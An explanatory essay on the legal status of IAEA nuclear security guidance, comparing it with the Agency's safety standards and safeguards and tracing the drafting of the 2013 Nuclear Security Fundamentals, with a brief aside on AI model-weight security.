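# Why IAEA nuclear security documents are guidance rather than binding standards

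## Nuclear safety, safeguards and security, and the rules for each

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Governments founded it in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to keep that use peaceful. It deals with three dangers from nuclear material on very different terms. It publishes safety standards to guard against accidents, and it sends inspectors to check that governments are not turning civilian material into weapons. It also publishes recommendations and guidance on protecting against theft and sabotage, but its experts review a state's guards and fences only when that state asks them to.

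The arrangement for theft is the puzzling one, because people who steal nuclear material in one country can use the bomb in another. A few kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium are enough for a weapon, as the former US arms control negotiator George Bunn pointed out in *Raising International Standards for Protecting Nuclear Materials from Theft and Sabotage* (2000). Laura Holgate, a former vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, writes in her foreword to the *Nuclear Security Briefing Book* by Barrow, Bowen and colleagues (2022) that nuclear security is "unquestionably the responsibility of each state", but that every state also has a stake in how its neighbours, allies and rivals handle it.

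### Who decides what at the Agency

All the member states meet once a year in the General Conference, which approves the Agency's programme and budget. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, meets five times a year, according to the IAEA's *Policy-making Bodies*. The Secretariat is the Agency's staff, including its inspectors, and is led by the Director General. Its officials prepare the security guidance with experts from member states.

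Each state has one vote in either the Conference or the Board, and most decisions need only a simple majority, but the Agency is not a legislature. Its Statute, printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), allows the Conference to discuss anything within the Agency's field and make recommendations on it to the members or the Board. A Conference resolution on how to guard plutonium is therefore advice to governments, however many of them voted for it. The Board has authority to carry out the Agency's functions, so it has only the powers over a state that the Statute, or an agreement with that state, gives it.

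### A leak, a diversion and a theft

A state without nuclear weapons might store separated plutonium, which a chemical plant has extracted from spent reactor fuel, in sealed cans in a vault. Bunn put the total amount of separated civilian plutonium in 2000 at over 180,000 kilograms across about 12 countries, compared with roughly 250,000 kilograms in weapons or weapons reserves.

*Nuclear safety* means preventing accidents and limiting harm from radiation in normal use. The accidents are unintended, such as a leak from a corroded container, a filter failure or a tired operator dropping something. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by two IAEA advisory groups, traces accidents to faulty equipment, thin safety margins and unintentional human failings. The remedies are therefore generous margins, backup systems and competent staff.

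Other governments worry that the state that owns the cans of nuclear material might secretly move some of them to a bomb programme. *Safeguards* are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA tries to detect a state diverting nuclear material to weapons. The term can mislead newcomers because it suggests guards, but safeguards inspectors do not guard the material.

*Nuclear security* means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material. For the advisory groups, the worst case is that someone steals poorly protected material, builds a crude nuclear explosive from it and sets it off in a distant place. A saboteur might instead spread radioactivity by blowing up plutonium where it is kept.

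*Physical protection* is an older term than *nuclear security* and usually a narrower one. It refers to the guards, barriers, sensors and procedures that keep thieves and saboteurs from nuclear material and facilities. A draft IAEA glossary (2020) allows the two terms as synonyms where the context is clearly nuclear material and nuclear facilities. The draft adds that some people exclude computer security and material accounting from physical protection, and gives this as the reason for preferring to leave the term undefined.

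Safety and security measures often overlap. A thick wall, for example, both contains radiation and keeps out intruders. But an intruder can study the wall and choose another way in, while an accidental failure such as a corroding container involves no planning. This affects risk assessment. According to the glossary, safety analysts often calculate probabilities from the observed or modelled frequency of random events, whereas the likelihood of an attack usually depends on human decisions and is hard to quantify. Responsibilities also differ. For safety, the plant operator works out which accident the design must withstand, and the regulator reviews the result. For security, as the IAEA advisory groups describe it, the government specifies the attackers, including their number, their weapons and whether they have inside help. Publishing these details would help attackers, while openness about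 the causes of accidents tends to help everyone.

Safeguards and nuclear security guard against different actors. A safeguards inspector has to treat the state as a possible violator, whereas nuclear security relies on the state to protect the material. *Hiroshima Report 2023* (Hiroshima for Peace, 2023) notes that the IAEA's definition of nuclear security assumes threats from non-state actors such as terrorists. A heavily guarded vault can therefore be excellent security without giving any assurance against diversion, because the guards answer to the government that might order the material moved. A store can also have flawless accounts and an unlocked door, although the accounts will no longer match the contents if material is stolen.

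### What safeguards inspectors check

The state keeps the accounts for the plutonium store and reports them to the Agency. An inspector then compares the facility's books with the state's reports and checks that the material is there. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens this to a bank audit. The inspector counts and weighs the items, and uses radiation detectors to confirm what is inside a container without opening it. For a more exact answer, the inspector takes a small sample for a laboratory test that destroys it. Inspectors also check the building against the design the state submitted, and may take environmental samples, because traces of material can reveal work the state has not declared.

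Between visits, the IAEA monitors sites with seals and cameras. A seal shows the next inspector whether somebody has tampered with it, but it won't stop anyone determined to open the door. For one year of the Covid-19 pandemic, the IAEA reported 1,353 facilities and other locations under safeguards, 25,600 seals, 1,414 surveillance cameras and 2,975 verifications in the field.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection, and a 1972 model text sets out what their agreements with the Agency should contain. Under that text, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), safeguards have the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that material has not gone into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The Agency may ask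 only for the minimum information this purpose requires, and it must protect commercial and industrial secrets and avoid undue interference in how facilities are run. A state that regards some design information as especially sensitive can keep the documents in the country and have inspectors read them there.

Guarding against thieves falls outside that purpose. Bunn wrote that the Agency does not direct its inspectors to check physical protection, so they need not report whether walls and fences surround the material, whether sensors would detect its removal, whether the people with access have any security clearance, or whether armed guards are present. *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, a study by the contractor Stieff Research and Development Co. for the US Congress, records the Agency's own wording from the 1970s, which said that guarding the material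 was up to the state and that the Agency bore "no responsibility" for setting up the guards and barriers or for supervising them. The Agency could informally advise the state on what inspectors happened to observe during their normal work, and could help further only on request.

The consequences of a bad finding differ just as much, because a security weakness such as a hole in a fence does not start the formal reporting procedure that a safeguards breach does. According to the Stieff Research and Development Co. study's account of the Statute, inspectors who find that a state has broken its safeguards undertakings report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the state does not correct the breach, the Board must report it to all member states and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly.

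Safeguards help indirectly against theft. Bunn grants that seals, monitors and national accounts improve the physical security of the material they cover. An employee who steals plutonium, for example, leaves a shortfall that a count can reveal. But a count reveals a theft only after it has happened, and by then the material may be in another country. The NPT's inspection requirement also does not apply to the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) or to states that never joined. That makes some sense if the concern is new countries acquiring the bomb, but material in those states can be stolen too.

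### Treaties, recommendations and pledges

A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it. The International Peace Institute (2012) lists safeguards agreements as binding, along with the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty that opened for signature in 1980. It lists the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, published as information circular INFCIRC/225, as non-binding.

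INFCIRC/225 is a set of recommendations, so states are legally free to depart from it. Unlike a treaty, it has no parties; it is addressed to every country with nuclear material to protect. Since 2011 it has been part of the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Series*, which the Agency launched in 2006 and describes as "international consensus guidance". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), many national regulators report that their states follow the spirit of INFCIRC/225 without necessarily following it word for word.

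A political pledge is a public promise by a government that creates no legal duty. Over 140 states have written to the IAEA's Director General to commit themselves to the non-binding Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources. The Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings of national leaders between 2010 and 2016, produced 935 national commitments, most of which governments have met, according to Holgate's foreword.

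People who argue about these documents often confuse three questions: what a document is called, whether it is binding, and whether anyone outside the state checks that it is followed. Even specialists do this. The IAEA advisory groups describe the Code of Conduct as not legally binding, but in the next sentence they write that the states' commitment to it has become "a legal instrument". The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others, as a few cases show.

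| Document | Name | Binding on states? | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement under the NPT | Agreement | Yes, on the state that concludes it | Yes, by IAEA inspectors |
| The Convention | Convention | Yes, on its parties | No inspections |
| IAEA safety standards | Standards | No | Only at the state's request |
| INFCIRC/225 | Recommendations | No | Only at the state's request |
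| Code of Conduct on radioactive sources | Code | No, though over 140 states have pledged to follow it | No inspections |

According to the advisory groups, member states apply both the IAEA's safety standards and its security guidance voluntarily, and the Agency has no formal power to monitor either field. It has a legal right to inspect only under safeguards agreements. The contrast between safety and security is therefore partly one of names, although "standards" sounds stricter than "guidance".

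Binding documents are also not necessarily monitored more closely by outsiders than non-binding ones. The Convention creates legal duties but, as Bunn observed, has no provision for inspectors to verify that its parties fulfil them. The summit pledges were not binding, but leaders expected one another to report progress at the next summit, and Holgate thinks this expectation was part of why the pledges worked.

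Non-binding rules can also gain legal force later, through a separate agreement. An older IAEA text on safeguards, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, contains detailed rules on records, reports and inspections, but each rule binds a state only once the state and the Agency write it into an agreement. A recommendation on guarding plutonium could in principle become law in the same way, if governments were willing.

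### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Weight security means the measures that stop people from stealing or copying the weights without permission.

A government that worries about poorly secured AI model weights in another country is in a somewhat similar position to a state whose neighbour guards its plutonium badly. Would governments accept binding international rules on securing the weights of frontier models, the most capable ones, and would they let outsiders check?

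## Why the Agency issues safety standards but security guidance

The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, authorises it to adopt "standards of safety", but no article gives it an equivalent power for security. This difference explains fairly well where the terms "safety standards" and "security guidance" came from. It is a much weaker explanation of why governments have kept them, because member states could have closed the gap in more than one way.

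### Whom the safety standards bind

Article III.A.6 of the Statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), allows the Agency to write safety standards to protect health and reduce danger to life and property, including standards for working conditions. The Agency may apply them to its own operations and to operations using materials, services, equipment, facilities or information that it has supplied, arranged or supervised. It may also apply them to any other nuclear activity if the state concerned asks.

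Article III.A.6 gives the Agency no authority over a reactor that a government builds with its own money and suppliers, so the government can depart from every safety standard without breaching the Statute. If it asks the Agency for help obtaining fuel, however, it must sign an agreement to apply specified safety standards to the project. Agency inspectors may then check compliance, and the Agency may withdraw the fuel if the government fails to correct a breach. The inspectors must also check that the Agency's own operations comply with the health and safety measures it prescribes for others.

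The Agency's safety standards, like its security guidance, do not generally bind states. In 1995, three senior Agency officials, ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames, explained in *International law and nuclear energy* that the standards are mandatory for activities that the Agency assists and are otherwise recommendations. They noted that national regulators made wide use of the standards for nuclear power plants, which the Agency had first issued as codes of practice in 1978. But they judged that the international community at large was "not yet willing" to make those standards binding.

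Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, also issues safety standards, but ElBaradei and colleagues list those as mandatory, so the word "standards" does not by itself show whether a document is binding. Governments can evidently give an international body binding authority over nuclear safety when they want to, but they gave the IAEA much less authority.

Safeguards started from the same position. Under Article III.A.5, they apply to whatever the Agency supplies or supervises, and to other activities at a state's request. A later treaty, the NPT, made them compulsory for most countries. Safety also has treaties, but the main one for power plants, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, obliges its parties to take their own legislative and regulatory measures and to report on them. The Statute alone does not compel a state to accept inspectors or safety standards on its own projects.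 Article III.D adds that, subject to the Statute and to any agreements, the Agency must work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States".

### The missing power over security

Wolfram Tonhauser, then head of the nuclear and treaty law section of the Agency's legal office, pointed out in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (2009) that the Statute makes no explicit reference to setting technical standards outside safety. He named nuclear security and nuclear energy as two fields without such a reference.

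The 1956 drafters considered the risk of theft. They expected members to hand over nuclear material to the Agency, which would keep some of it in depots and pass it on to other members. Article IX.H therefore makes the Agency responsible for protecting material in its possession against unauthorised removal, sabotage and forcible seizure, and Article VII specifies that its staff includes guards. The drafters gave the Agency no corresponding power over material that states hold themselves.

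In practice, safety standards and security guidance differ less than their formal status suggests. Tonhauser wrote that the Agency's own operations and the projects it assists need to follow the relevant security recommendations, especially INFCIRC/225, basing this on the Statute's articles about supplying materials and assisting projects. ElBaradei and his co-authors had reported the same requirement in 1995. A state that accepts the Agency's help can therefore be bound by a security recommendation in much the same way as by a safety standard.

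*Establishing a sustainable regulatory framework for the security of radioactive sources* (Baciu, Stern and Zia, 2020), a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, attributes the difference in vocabulary to legal effect. According to the paper, the safety series contains "requirements" because safety standards bind the Agency and the operations it assists, while the security series contains "recommendations". But if INFCIRC/225 also applies to assisted projects, its legal effect on them is nearly the same as that of the safety standards. The legal basis is different, because Article III.A.6 explicitly names safety standards, whereas the Agency's lawyers have to derive the security obligation from articles written mainly about other things.

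### The two series, tier by tier

Both series run from general principles at the top to practical detail at the bottom. In the table, the approvals for the safety series are those Tonhauser described in 2009. The entries for the security series follow the IAEA's 2018 guide *Developing Regulations and Associated Administrative Measures for Nuclear Security*.

| Tier | Safety Standards Series | Who approves | Nuclear Security Series | Who approves |
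|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Safety Fundamentals: the objective and ten principles | Board of Governors | Nuclear Security Fundamentals: the objective and essential elements of a state's security regime | Nuclear Security Guidance Committee |
| Second | Safety Requirements: what governments and others "shall" do | Board of Governors | Nuclear Security Recommendations: what states "should" do | The same committee |
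| Third | Safety Guides: how to meet the requirements | The Director General issues them | Implementing Guides: how states "could" carry out the recommendations | The same committee |
| Fourth | None | n/a | Technical Guidance: details on particular subjects | The same committee |

The difference in force between "shall" and "should" is smaller than the words suggest. One safety requirement begins "The government shall ensure" and calls for arrangements to coordinate safety with security, but it creates no legal duty for a state acting without Agency help. In the security series, "should" has a stronger meaning than in ordinary English. According to the editorial note in the IAEA guide, it signals an international consensus that states need to take the recommended measure or an equivalent one. A state may choose another way of reaching the same result, but "should" does not mean that the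 result is optional.

Safety standards and security guidance differed more in the procedures used to produce them than in their verbs. Tonhauser described standing safety committees, on subjects such as radiation, transport and waste, that worked by consensus under a commission of 28 technical specialists. Lawyers took no part, so the "shall" in a safety requirement came from technical experts rather than treaty drafters. The Agency had produced more than 200 safety standards by then.

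Security documents went through a shorter process. Either the department concerned picked technical experts for informal meetings, or the Secretariat set up a working group open to all member states. The resulting documents generally did not go to the Board.

That changed in March 2012, when the Agency formed the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee. Its members represent their governments and approve each publication's outline and drafts, and every member state has 120 days to comment. The Agency's description of this procedure covers all four tiers but leaves open whether publications in any tier also go to the Board.

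The two fields have moved closer in other ways since Tonhauser wrote. Safety committees now review security drafts that touch on safety. The Agency's two advisory groups produced their first joint report in 2023, according to the IAEA's *Interfaces and Synergies Between Nuclear Security and Safety*. An IAEA planning document proposes a publication that would belong to both series. Baciu and her co-authors call the drafting and review processes "fully integrated". Even so, the safety documents are still called standards and the security documents guidance, although the security series has grown to 43 publications by the IAEA's count.

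### What the label changes

Whether the Agency calls a document a standard or guidance makes no legal difference to a state that runs its own nuclear programme without Agency help. Renaming INFCIRC/225 a security standard would not oblige such a state to follow it.

The safety standards and security guidance also overlap in content. Baciu and colleagues compared the two series' provisions for governments on regulating radioactive sources, such as those used in hospitals and industry, and sorted the topics into identical, similar, different and unique. More than 55 per cent of the main topics addressed to states were common to both series, most of them in similar form. For example, both call for a national register of radioactive sources, and a single register satisfies both. The percentages depend on how the researchers divided up the topics, and the comparison did not cover plutonium or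 enriched uranium. Still, the results give little support to the idea that governments reserved the word "standards" for an entirely different sort of advice.

The label does affect the security documents' standing. In *The IAEA's Nuclear Security Role* (2013), Trevor Findlay, a scholar of the Agency's security work, writes that one of the documents' greatest drawbacks is that people do not consider them the equivalent of the safety standards, "although those, too, are non-binding".

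Some of that rank comes from the Board's approval. A government with a seat on the Board would find it awkward to dismiss an approved Safety Requirement at home as the opinion of some experts in Vienna. In 2009 most security recommendations lacked that approval. The new committee has narrowed the difference because it is open to all member states, but its members are senior experts, whose approval carries less political weight than the Board's.

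A document's status as a standard or as guidance may also affect how governments later use it. Tonhauser observed that the conventions and codes of conduct on nuclear safety drew on the Agency's technical standards, and that international rules for air and sea transport had incorporated its regulations for moving radioactive material. However, states have also written INFCIRC/225 into agreements with each other, even though it is not called a standard.

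### Was the choice deliberate?

The Agency's own explanation is very thin. Tonhauser wrote that the elaborate procedure for safety standards does not extend to security and energy "for various reasons", and repeated the phrase in his conclusion, but never listed the reasons. Without a decision in which governments said why they wanted guidance, the evidence of motive is indirect and comes from legal texts, budgets and the later conduct of states.

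One possibility is that the Statute left the Agency no choice. The best evidence for this is the similarity between security and nuclear energy documents described in Tonhauser's paper. Both lacked an explicit basis in the Statute, took the form of recommendations and were generally issued without Board approval. Advice on nuclear energy does not usually include sensitive details such as the number of guards at a gate, so fear of exposing military or police secrets can hardly be the full explanation for treating both fields this way. Perhaps the Agency used formal standards where Article III.A.6 provided for them and less formal documents everywhere else.

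The *Nuclear Security Primer* (2014) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) suggests that the Statute's provisions on health and safety could be read as including security "if the member states agreed to do so". Article III.A.6 refers to danger to life and property, which the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb would certainly pose. But Article IX lists "physical safeguards" and "adequate health and safety measures" separately among the Agency's needs for its own depots, which suggests that the drafters saw guarding material and protecting health as different jobs. Neither reading is absurd, but NTI's condition matters most because it makes the answer depend on what governments wanted rather than on the Statute's wording.

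Member states could have got around the wording by amending the Statute, but this takes a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. That is difficult enough that the lack of an amendment proves little. Member states could also write a treaty, which needs no power under Article III.A.6. Findlay (2014), in *Beyond Nuclear Summitry*, dates the Agency's work on physical protection guidelines to 1970 and reports that by 1974 the Agency was studying a binding convention and "quietly advocating" one. The lack of an explicit mandate had not stopped it from working on guidelines or advocating a convention. It also seems unlikely that the Secretariat issued recommendations because it thought they were enough.

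The other possible explanation is that states did not want the Agency to have more authority over security. In 2014, Findlay described security as the Agency's newest and least developed mandate, and in some quarters still its most contested, notably for Russia and some of the more radical members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group made up largely of developing countries. In 2016, Russia objected that a ministerial declaration on nuclear security put too little emphasis on the prerogatives of states, but let it pass by consensus (Findlay 2019, *The IAEA's Role in Nuclear Security Since 2016*).

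The way governments funded the work also suggests that they did not want a strong central authority on security. According to Findlay's 2013 study, security received just €4.6 million from the regular budget, to which all members must contribute. This was 13.5 per cent of the budget of the department that handles both safety and security. About 80 per cent of the money for security came from voluntary contributions, and donors attached conditions to 90 per cent of what they gave, such as where the Agency could spend it. However, governments can also be stingy with international organisations for reasons unrelated to security.

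This evidence has two weaknesses. First, nearly all of it dates from the 2010s, but the Agency was already calling its advice on physical protection "recommendations" in the 1970s, so the evidence better explains why the arrangement lasted than why it began. Second, reluctance to accept binding rules was never limited to security. ElBaradei and his co-authors were writing about reactor safety when they said that states were "not yet willing". This general reluctance explains why neither series binds states, but not why only one is called "standards", since the name itself would have placed no legal obligation on governments.

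The Agency may also have had a more practical motive, since advice is easier to agree on and quicker to spread. Tonhauser thought that non-binding instruments had sometimes done better than treaties. His example was the Code of Conduct on radioactive sources, which had gained political commitments from 94 states since 2003. Over the same period, by his count, only 10 states had agreed to be bound by the Convention on Nuclear Safety and 47 by the Convention on physical protection. The comparison overstates the Code's advantage, because both treaties had been open for years before 2003, so many of the states most interested in joining would already have done so, and writing a letter of support is much less work than ratifying a treaty. But it shows that a senior lawyer at the Agency saw non-binding documents as more than a second-best option.

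The strongest sign that states chose guidance deliberately is the security mandate they eventually gave the Agency. According to Findlay, the Agency's role in security grew from "practically zero" through resolutions of the General Conference and directions from the Board. The first element of the Agency's programme for 2018 and 2019 was to establish "comprehensive nuclear security guidance" and promote its use through peer reviews, advisory services and training. Governments settled on this role decades after the Agency's Statute was drafted in 1956, although they could have given the Agency a standard-setting role in security instead.

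Security documents have also kept the guidance label since the dispute over the Agency's mandate ended. Findlay writes in a later chapter, *The IAEA's Critical Role in Nuclear Security*, that member states at first contested whether the mandate covered security but now universally accept that it does. If doubts about the mandate had been the main obstacle to merging the safety and security series, they could have been merged once those doubts were settled. Yet the guidance committee's members agreed at their 27th meeting, which preceded one planned for December 2025, to keep the two frameworks "separate but coordinated", according to the chair's report on the website of the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI). This fits the view that governments prefer the current arrangement. It could also reflect habit, or the fact that security drafts can involve confidential material, which is easier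 to handle in a separate process.

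## What the Nuclear Security Fundamentals ask of states

The top document of the Nuclear Security Series is the plainest record of what governments could agree on. The IAEA published it in February 2013 as *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime*, usually known as the Fundamentals. Its ten pages of text describe in general terms what a country should have in place, and the other documents in the series build on them. Neither the text nor the five pages of definitions that accompany it set a required number of guards, a response time or a minimum prison sentence.

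### The objective and the twelve elements

The objective is to protect people, property, society and the environment from the harm that a "nuclear security event" could do. Such an event is anything with actual or potential implications for nuclear security that somebody must address. This definition is slightly circular because the list of definitions has no entry for "nuclear security" itself, although the opening paragraph describes it in much the usual way. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), a plan for revising the text, lists the missing definition among the gaps to fill.

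To meet the objective, each state should set up a *nuclear security regime*, a national system made up of the country's nuclear security laws, the institutions that apply them, and the equipment and procedures used to prevent, detect and respond to malicious acts. The document describes this system in a single list of twelve "essential elements", which can be sorted into five groups.

Elements 1, 2, 3 and 5 concern law and responsibility. Element 1 makes the state responsible for having a nuclear security regime, and element 2 calls for a clear division of work among regulators, police, border officials and licence holders. Element 3, the longest, calls for regulators to have enough authority, money and staff, and to be independent of the companies they regulate and of anyone who promotes nuclear energy. It also covers licensing, the confidentiality of sensitive information, and enforcement,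 and it gives licence holders the prime responsibility for security at their own sites. Element 5 covers criminal law, including penalties in proportion to the possible harm.

Under Elements 7, 8 and 9, the state assesses who might attack, works out which targets would cause the most damage if attacked, and divides its resources accordingly. Element 9 names two methods for this, a *graded approach* (stronger protection where the consequences would be worse) and *defence in depth* (successive layers of protection).

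Elements 10 and 11 deal with a theft or attack that is under way or has already happened. They cover detection at facilities, borders and major public events, then response plans, exercises and the recovery of missing material.

Elements 4 and 6 cover international transport and cooperation between states. A state remains responsible for material it ships abroad until another state properly takes over. It should also name contact points, warn any other states an incident might affect, and answer requests for help, such as help recovering stolen material.

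Element 12 is about keeping all of this working over the years, through training, maintenance, budgets and measures to stop insiders from becoming threats.

Nearly all the elements are written in the present tense ("A nuclear security regime ensures that..."), which is unusual for a document of advice and makes them read as a description of a good national system. A single sentence above the list makes them advice, with the words "should be applied insofar as reasonable and practicable".

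### What the wording leaves to the state

Under paragraph 1.4, responsibility for a country's nuclear security "rests entirely with the State", which "has to ensure" that material and facilities under its jurisdiction are secure. Responsibility here means both a duty and an authority. "Has to ensure" is among the strongest expressions of duty in the document. "Entirely" adds little to that duty and mainly rules out anyone else sharing the authority.

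In the next sentence of paragraph 1.4, each state creates its own regime, "appropriate to that State". This phrase seems to be more about who decides what is appropriate than about scale, since it comes straight after the sentence on responsibility and the graded approach in element 9 already allows for differences in scale. A text for every member state has to allow for those differences because a country with only a few radioactive sources in hospitals does not need the armed guards that a plutonium vault needs.

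The phrase "insofar as reasonable and practicable" applies to all twelve elements, and the document gives no one the authority to judge what is practicable. A poor country might be unable to afford an independent regulator, but a rich one could also cite cost or secrecy, and other governments would have no procedure for contesting the claim.

Under paragraph 1.14, the Fundamentals cover material under regulatory control only if it is for civil use, though states may decide whether to extend them further. By Bunn's figures for 2000, this limit excludes more than half of the world's separated plutonium, which was in weapons or weapons reserves. The limit does not apply to material that has escaped control, so the elements on detection and recovery would cover plutonium stolen from a weapons plant, even if the Fundamentals did not cover the plant itself.

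Some of the states' discretion comes from the definitions. Radioactive material is whatever national law or a national regulator designates as such, and the Agency's safety standards define it only if a state has designated nothing. A "major public event" is one that the state has determined is a potential target. Eight of the twelve elements use the word "appropriate" or a word derived from it.

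The elements are specific enough in places for a state to fall short of them. For example, a regulator that sits inside the ministry promoting nuclear power and depends on it for money is difficult to reconcile with element 3. But the elements include no outside body that could point this out. Element 3 mentions "verification", but this means the state checking its own licence holders. No element provides for the state to report to the Agency on its regime or admit foreign inspectors.

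All of this is hard to reconcile with paragraph 1.5, where states recognise that nuclear security in one of them "might depend on" how effective the regimes in others are. If that is true, a government has a stake in how its neighbour guards plutonium, but paragraph 1.4 gives it no say. Paragraph 1.5 concludes only that states increasingly need "appropriate international cooperation". Element 7 comes closest to addressing the neighbour's interest, since it calls for each state to assess dangerous groups on its own territory even if their targets are abroad. Element 6 adds warnings of incidents and credible threats, "as appropriate". Neither element entitles a government to find out, before an incident, whether its neighbour's security measures work.

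### One element and two governments

Element 7, on assessing threats, has three parts and is a good test because much else depends on it. Suppose two governments each have a vault of separated plutonium, and both claim to follow the element.

- **Identify and assess threats from inside and outside the country.** The first government has its intelligence services, police and army study recent attacks and smuggling cases, and then specify how many attackers the vault must withstand and with what weapons. The second has two officials read the year's police and foreign ministry reports and conclude that no credible group exists.
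- **Keep the assessment up to date.** The first government reviews its assessment every year and after any serious incident. The second holds a short meeting every few years and puts a new date on the old conclusion.
- **Use the assessment.** The first government writes the specified attackers into the vault's licence and stages mock attacks to test the guards. The second cites its reassuring conclusion as the reason for leaving the guards unarmed.

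The second government's claim is weak, but the wording of element 7 does not clearly rule it out. Other states could not easily test the claim, because both governments would sensibly keep their assessments secret, as element 3 encourages. A weak assessment also affects the rest of the regime, because element 9 bases the division of resources on the state's own view of the threat. A government that sees no threat can therefore spend very little and still be consistent with element 9.

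Element 7 does set a minimum. A government that had no threat assessment, or that ignored foreign groups, could not claim to follow it unless it argued that doing more was impracticable. The more detailed recommendations lower in the series are supposed to narrow states' discretion further, but they are not binding either.

### How the text changed after September 2010

The Agency held two technical meetings on the text in Vienna, in November 2009 and in August and September 2010, both open to all interested member states. After the second, it sent the draft to every member state for 120 days of comment, and a panel of government representatives resolved the comments. Revision 17.04 of the draft, the IAEA's *Fundamentals of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2010), is dated 13 September 2010, so it is probably close to what governments received. The table compares it with the final version.

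| Subject | Draft of September 2010 | Final text of 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | "rests with the State" | "rests entirely with the State" | Stronger claim for the state |
| Kind of regime | No such sentence | Each state creates one "appropriate to that State" | New discretion |
| Effect of other states' regimes | "depends on" | "might depend on" | Weaker |
| International cooperation | Increasing need for it | Increasing need for "appropriate" cooperation | Weaker |
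| State responsibility (element 1) | "Responsibility rests with the State" | The same | None |
| Scope | Civil material only, if under regulatory control | The same | None in substance |
| General qualifier | "insofar as reasonable and practicable" | The same | None |
| Breaches of security rules (element 3) | Sanctions "and criminal or civil penalties" | Sanctions | Less specific |
| Alleged offenders (element 5) | Prosecution or extradition | Prosecution "or, as appropriate, extradition" | Softer |
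| International emergency help (element 11) | Plans take it "into account" | Plans ensure "effective use" of it | Firmer |
| Upkeep (element 12) | Maintenance and evaluation | The same plus training, "routinely" | Firmer |

The four changes in the background paragraphs all favour the state, and so does a smaller edit. In the draft, the sentence on nuclear terrorism began with "However" and came directly after the one on state responsibility, so the threat seemed to qualify that responsibility. The final text omits "However" and puts the threat in its own paragraph.

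This may be less significant than it looks. "Might depend" is arguably more accurate than "depends", since not every country is exposed to every other country's failures. "Entirely" was also standard language by then. It appears in both the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2012* and the General Conference's resolution of that September, so the editors may have matched a formula that governments were already using. The Agency's foreword does not record which governments asked for which changes.

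The final version of the elements is vaguer than the draft about penalties and extradition, but it adds vulnerability to the factors that decide how much protection a target gets. It also adds help with nuclear forensics (tracing where seized material came from) and a mention of cyber security. Governments evidently accepted a somewhat fuller description of a good national regime while tightening the language about whose regime it was. The most important qualifiers, on practicability and civil use, were already in the draft before the final round of edits.

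### What the Board's endorsement did

The Nuclear Security Guidance Committee approved the text at its first meeting, on 12 to 14 June 2012, and then recommended sending it to the Board of Governors. According to the IAEA, 53 people from 40 member states attended the meeting, where the committee also discussed its terms of reference. In a statement to the Board that September, the Director General said the document was before it "for endorsement" (IAEA, 2012). The Board's session ended on 14 September.

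Sources differ on what to call the result. A notice from the IAEA (2012) has the Board approving "a revised version" of the Fundamentals, while the foreword to the published text has the Board endorsing it. NucNet's *IAEA Head Calls for Ratification of Nuclear Security Amendment* (2012) describes it as the first security guidance document that anyone had proposed to the Board and that the Board had endorsed. There was at least an earlier attempt. A document from the IAEA (2001) records that an expert meeting asked the Director General to submit a set of physical protection principles for endorsement as "a Security Fundamentals document". (Similar principles later went into the Amendment.)

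The choice between "approved" and "endorsed" makes no legal difference, because the Agency "can only make recommendations, not regulations", according to a factsheet from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS, 2013). Endorsement set no deadline, started no reporting procedure and gave inspectors no new task. States outside the Board had no vote on it. If a state later accepts the Fundamentals in a contract or joins other governments in a pledge to follow them, any commitment comes from that act, not from the Board's decision.

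The Board's backing gave standing to the Nuclear Security Fundamentals, the top document in the Nuclear Security Series, as it already had to the Safety Fundamentals. The Secretariat could now build the rest of the security series on a text that governments had supported at the highest level short of the General Conference.

The General Conference's resolution of 21 September, *Nuclear Security* (IAEA, 2012), "welcomes" the Board's endorsement of the Fundamentals and encourages states to take the Nuclear Security Series into account "as appropriate". This falls short of endorsing the Fundamentals, so NucNet's report that the Conference also endorsed them is overstated.

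Delegates understood that "as appropriate" can weaken a provision. The IAEA's *Record of the Fifth Meeting* (2012) covers a committee debate on the resolution two days before its adoption. Russia wanted to insert the phrase into a different paragraph, which calls on states to ensure that security measures do not hamper peaceful nuclear cooperation. The Philippines asked who would determine appropriateness and called it "a very subjective concept". Brazil, Egypt, Argentina, South Africa and four other countries backed the Philippines, and the final paragraph does not contain the phrase. These countries were resisting a qualifier that could have let other governments reduce their access to nuclear technology. Nobody in that debate objected to the phrase in the paragraph on security guidance, where each state would decide for itself what was appropriate.

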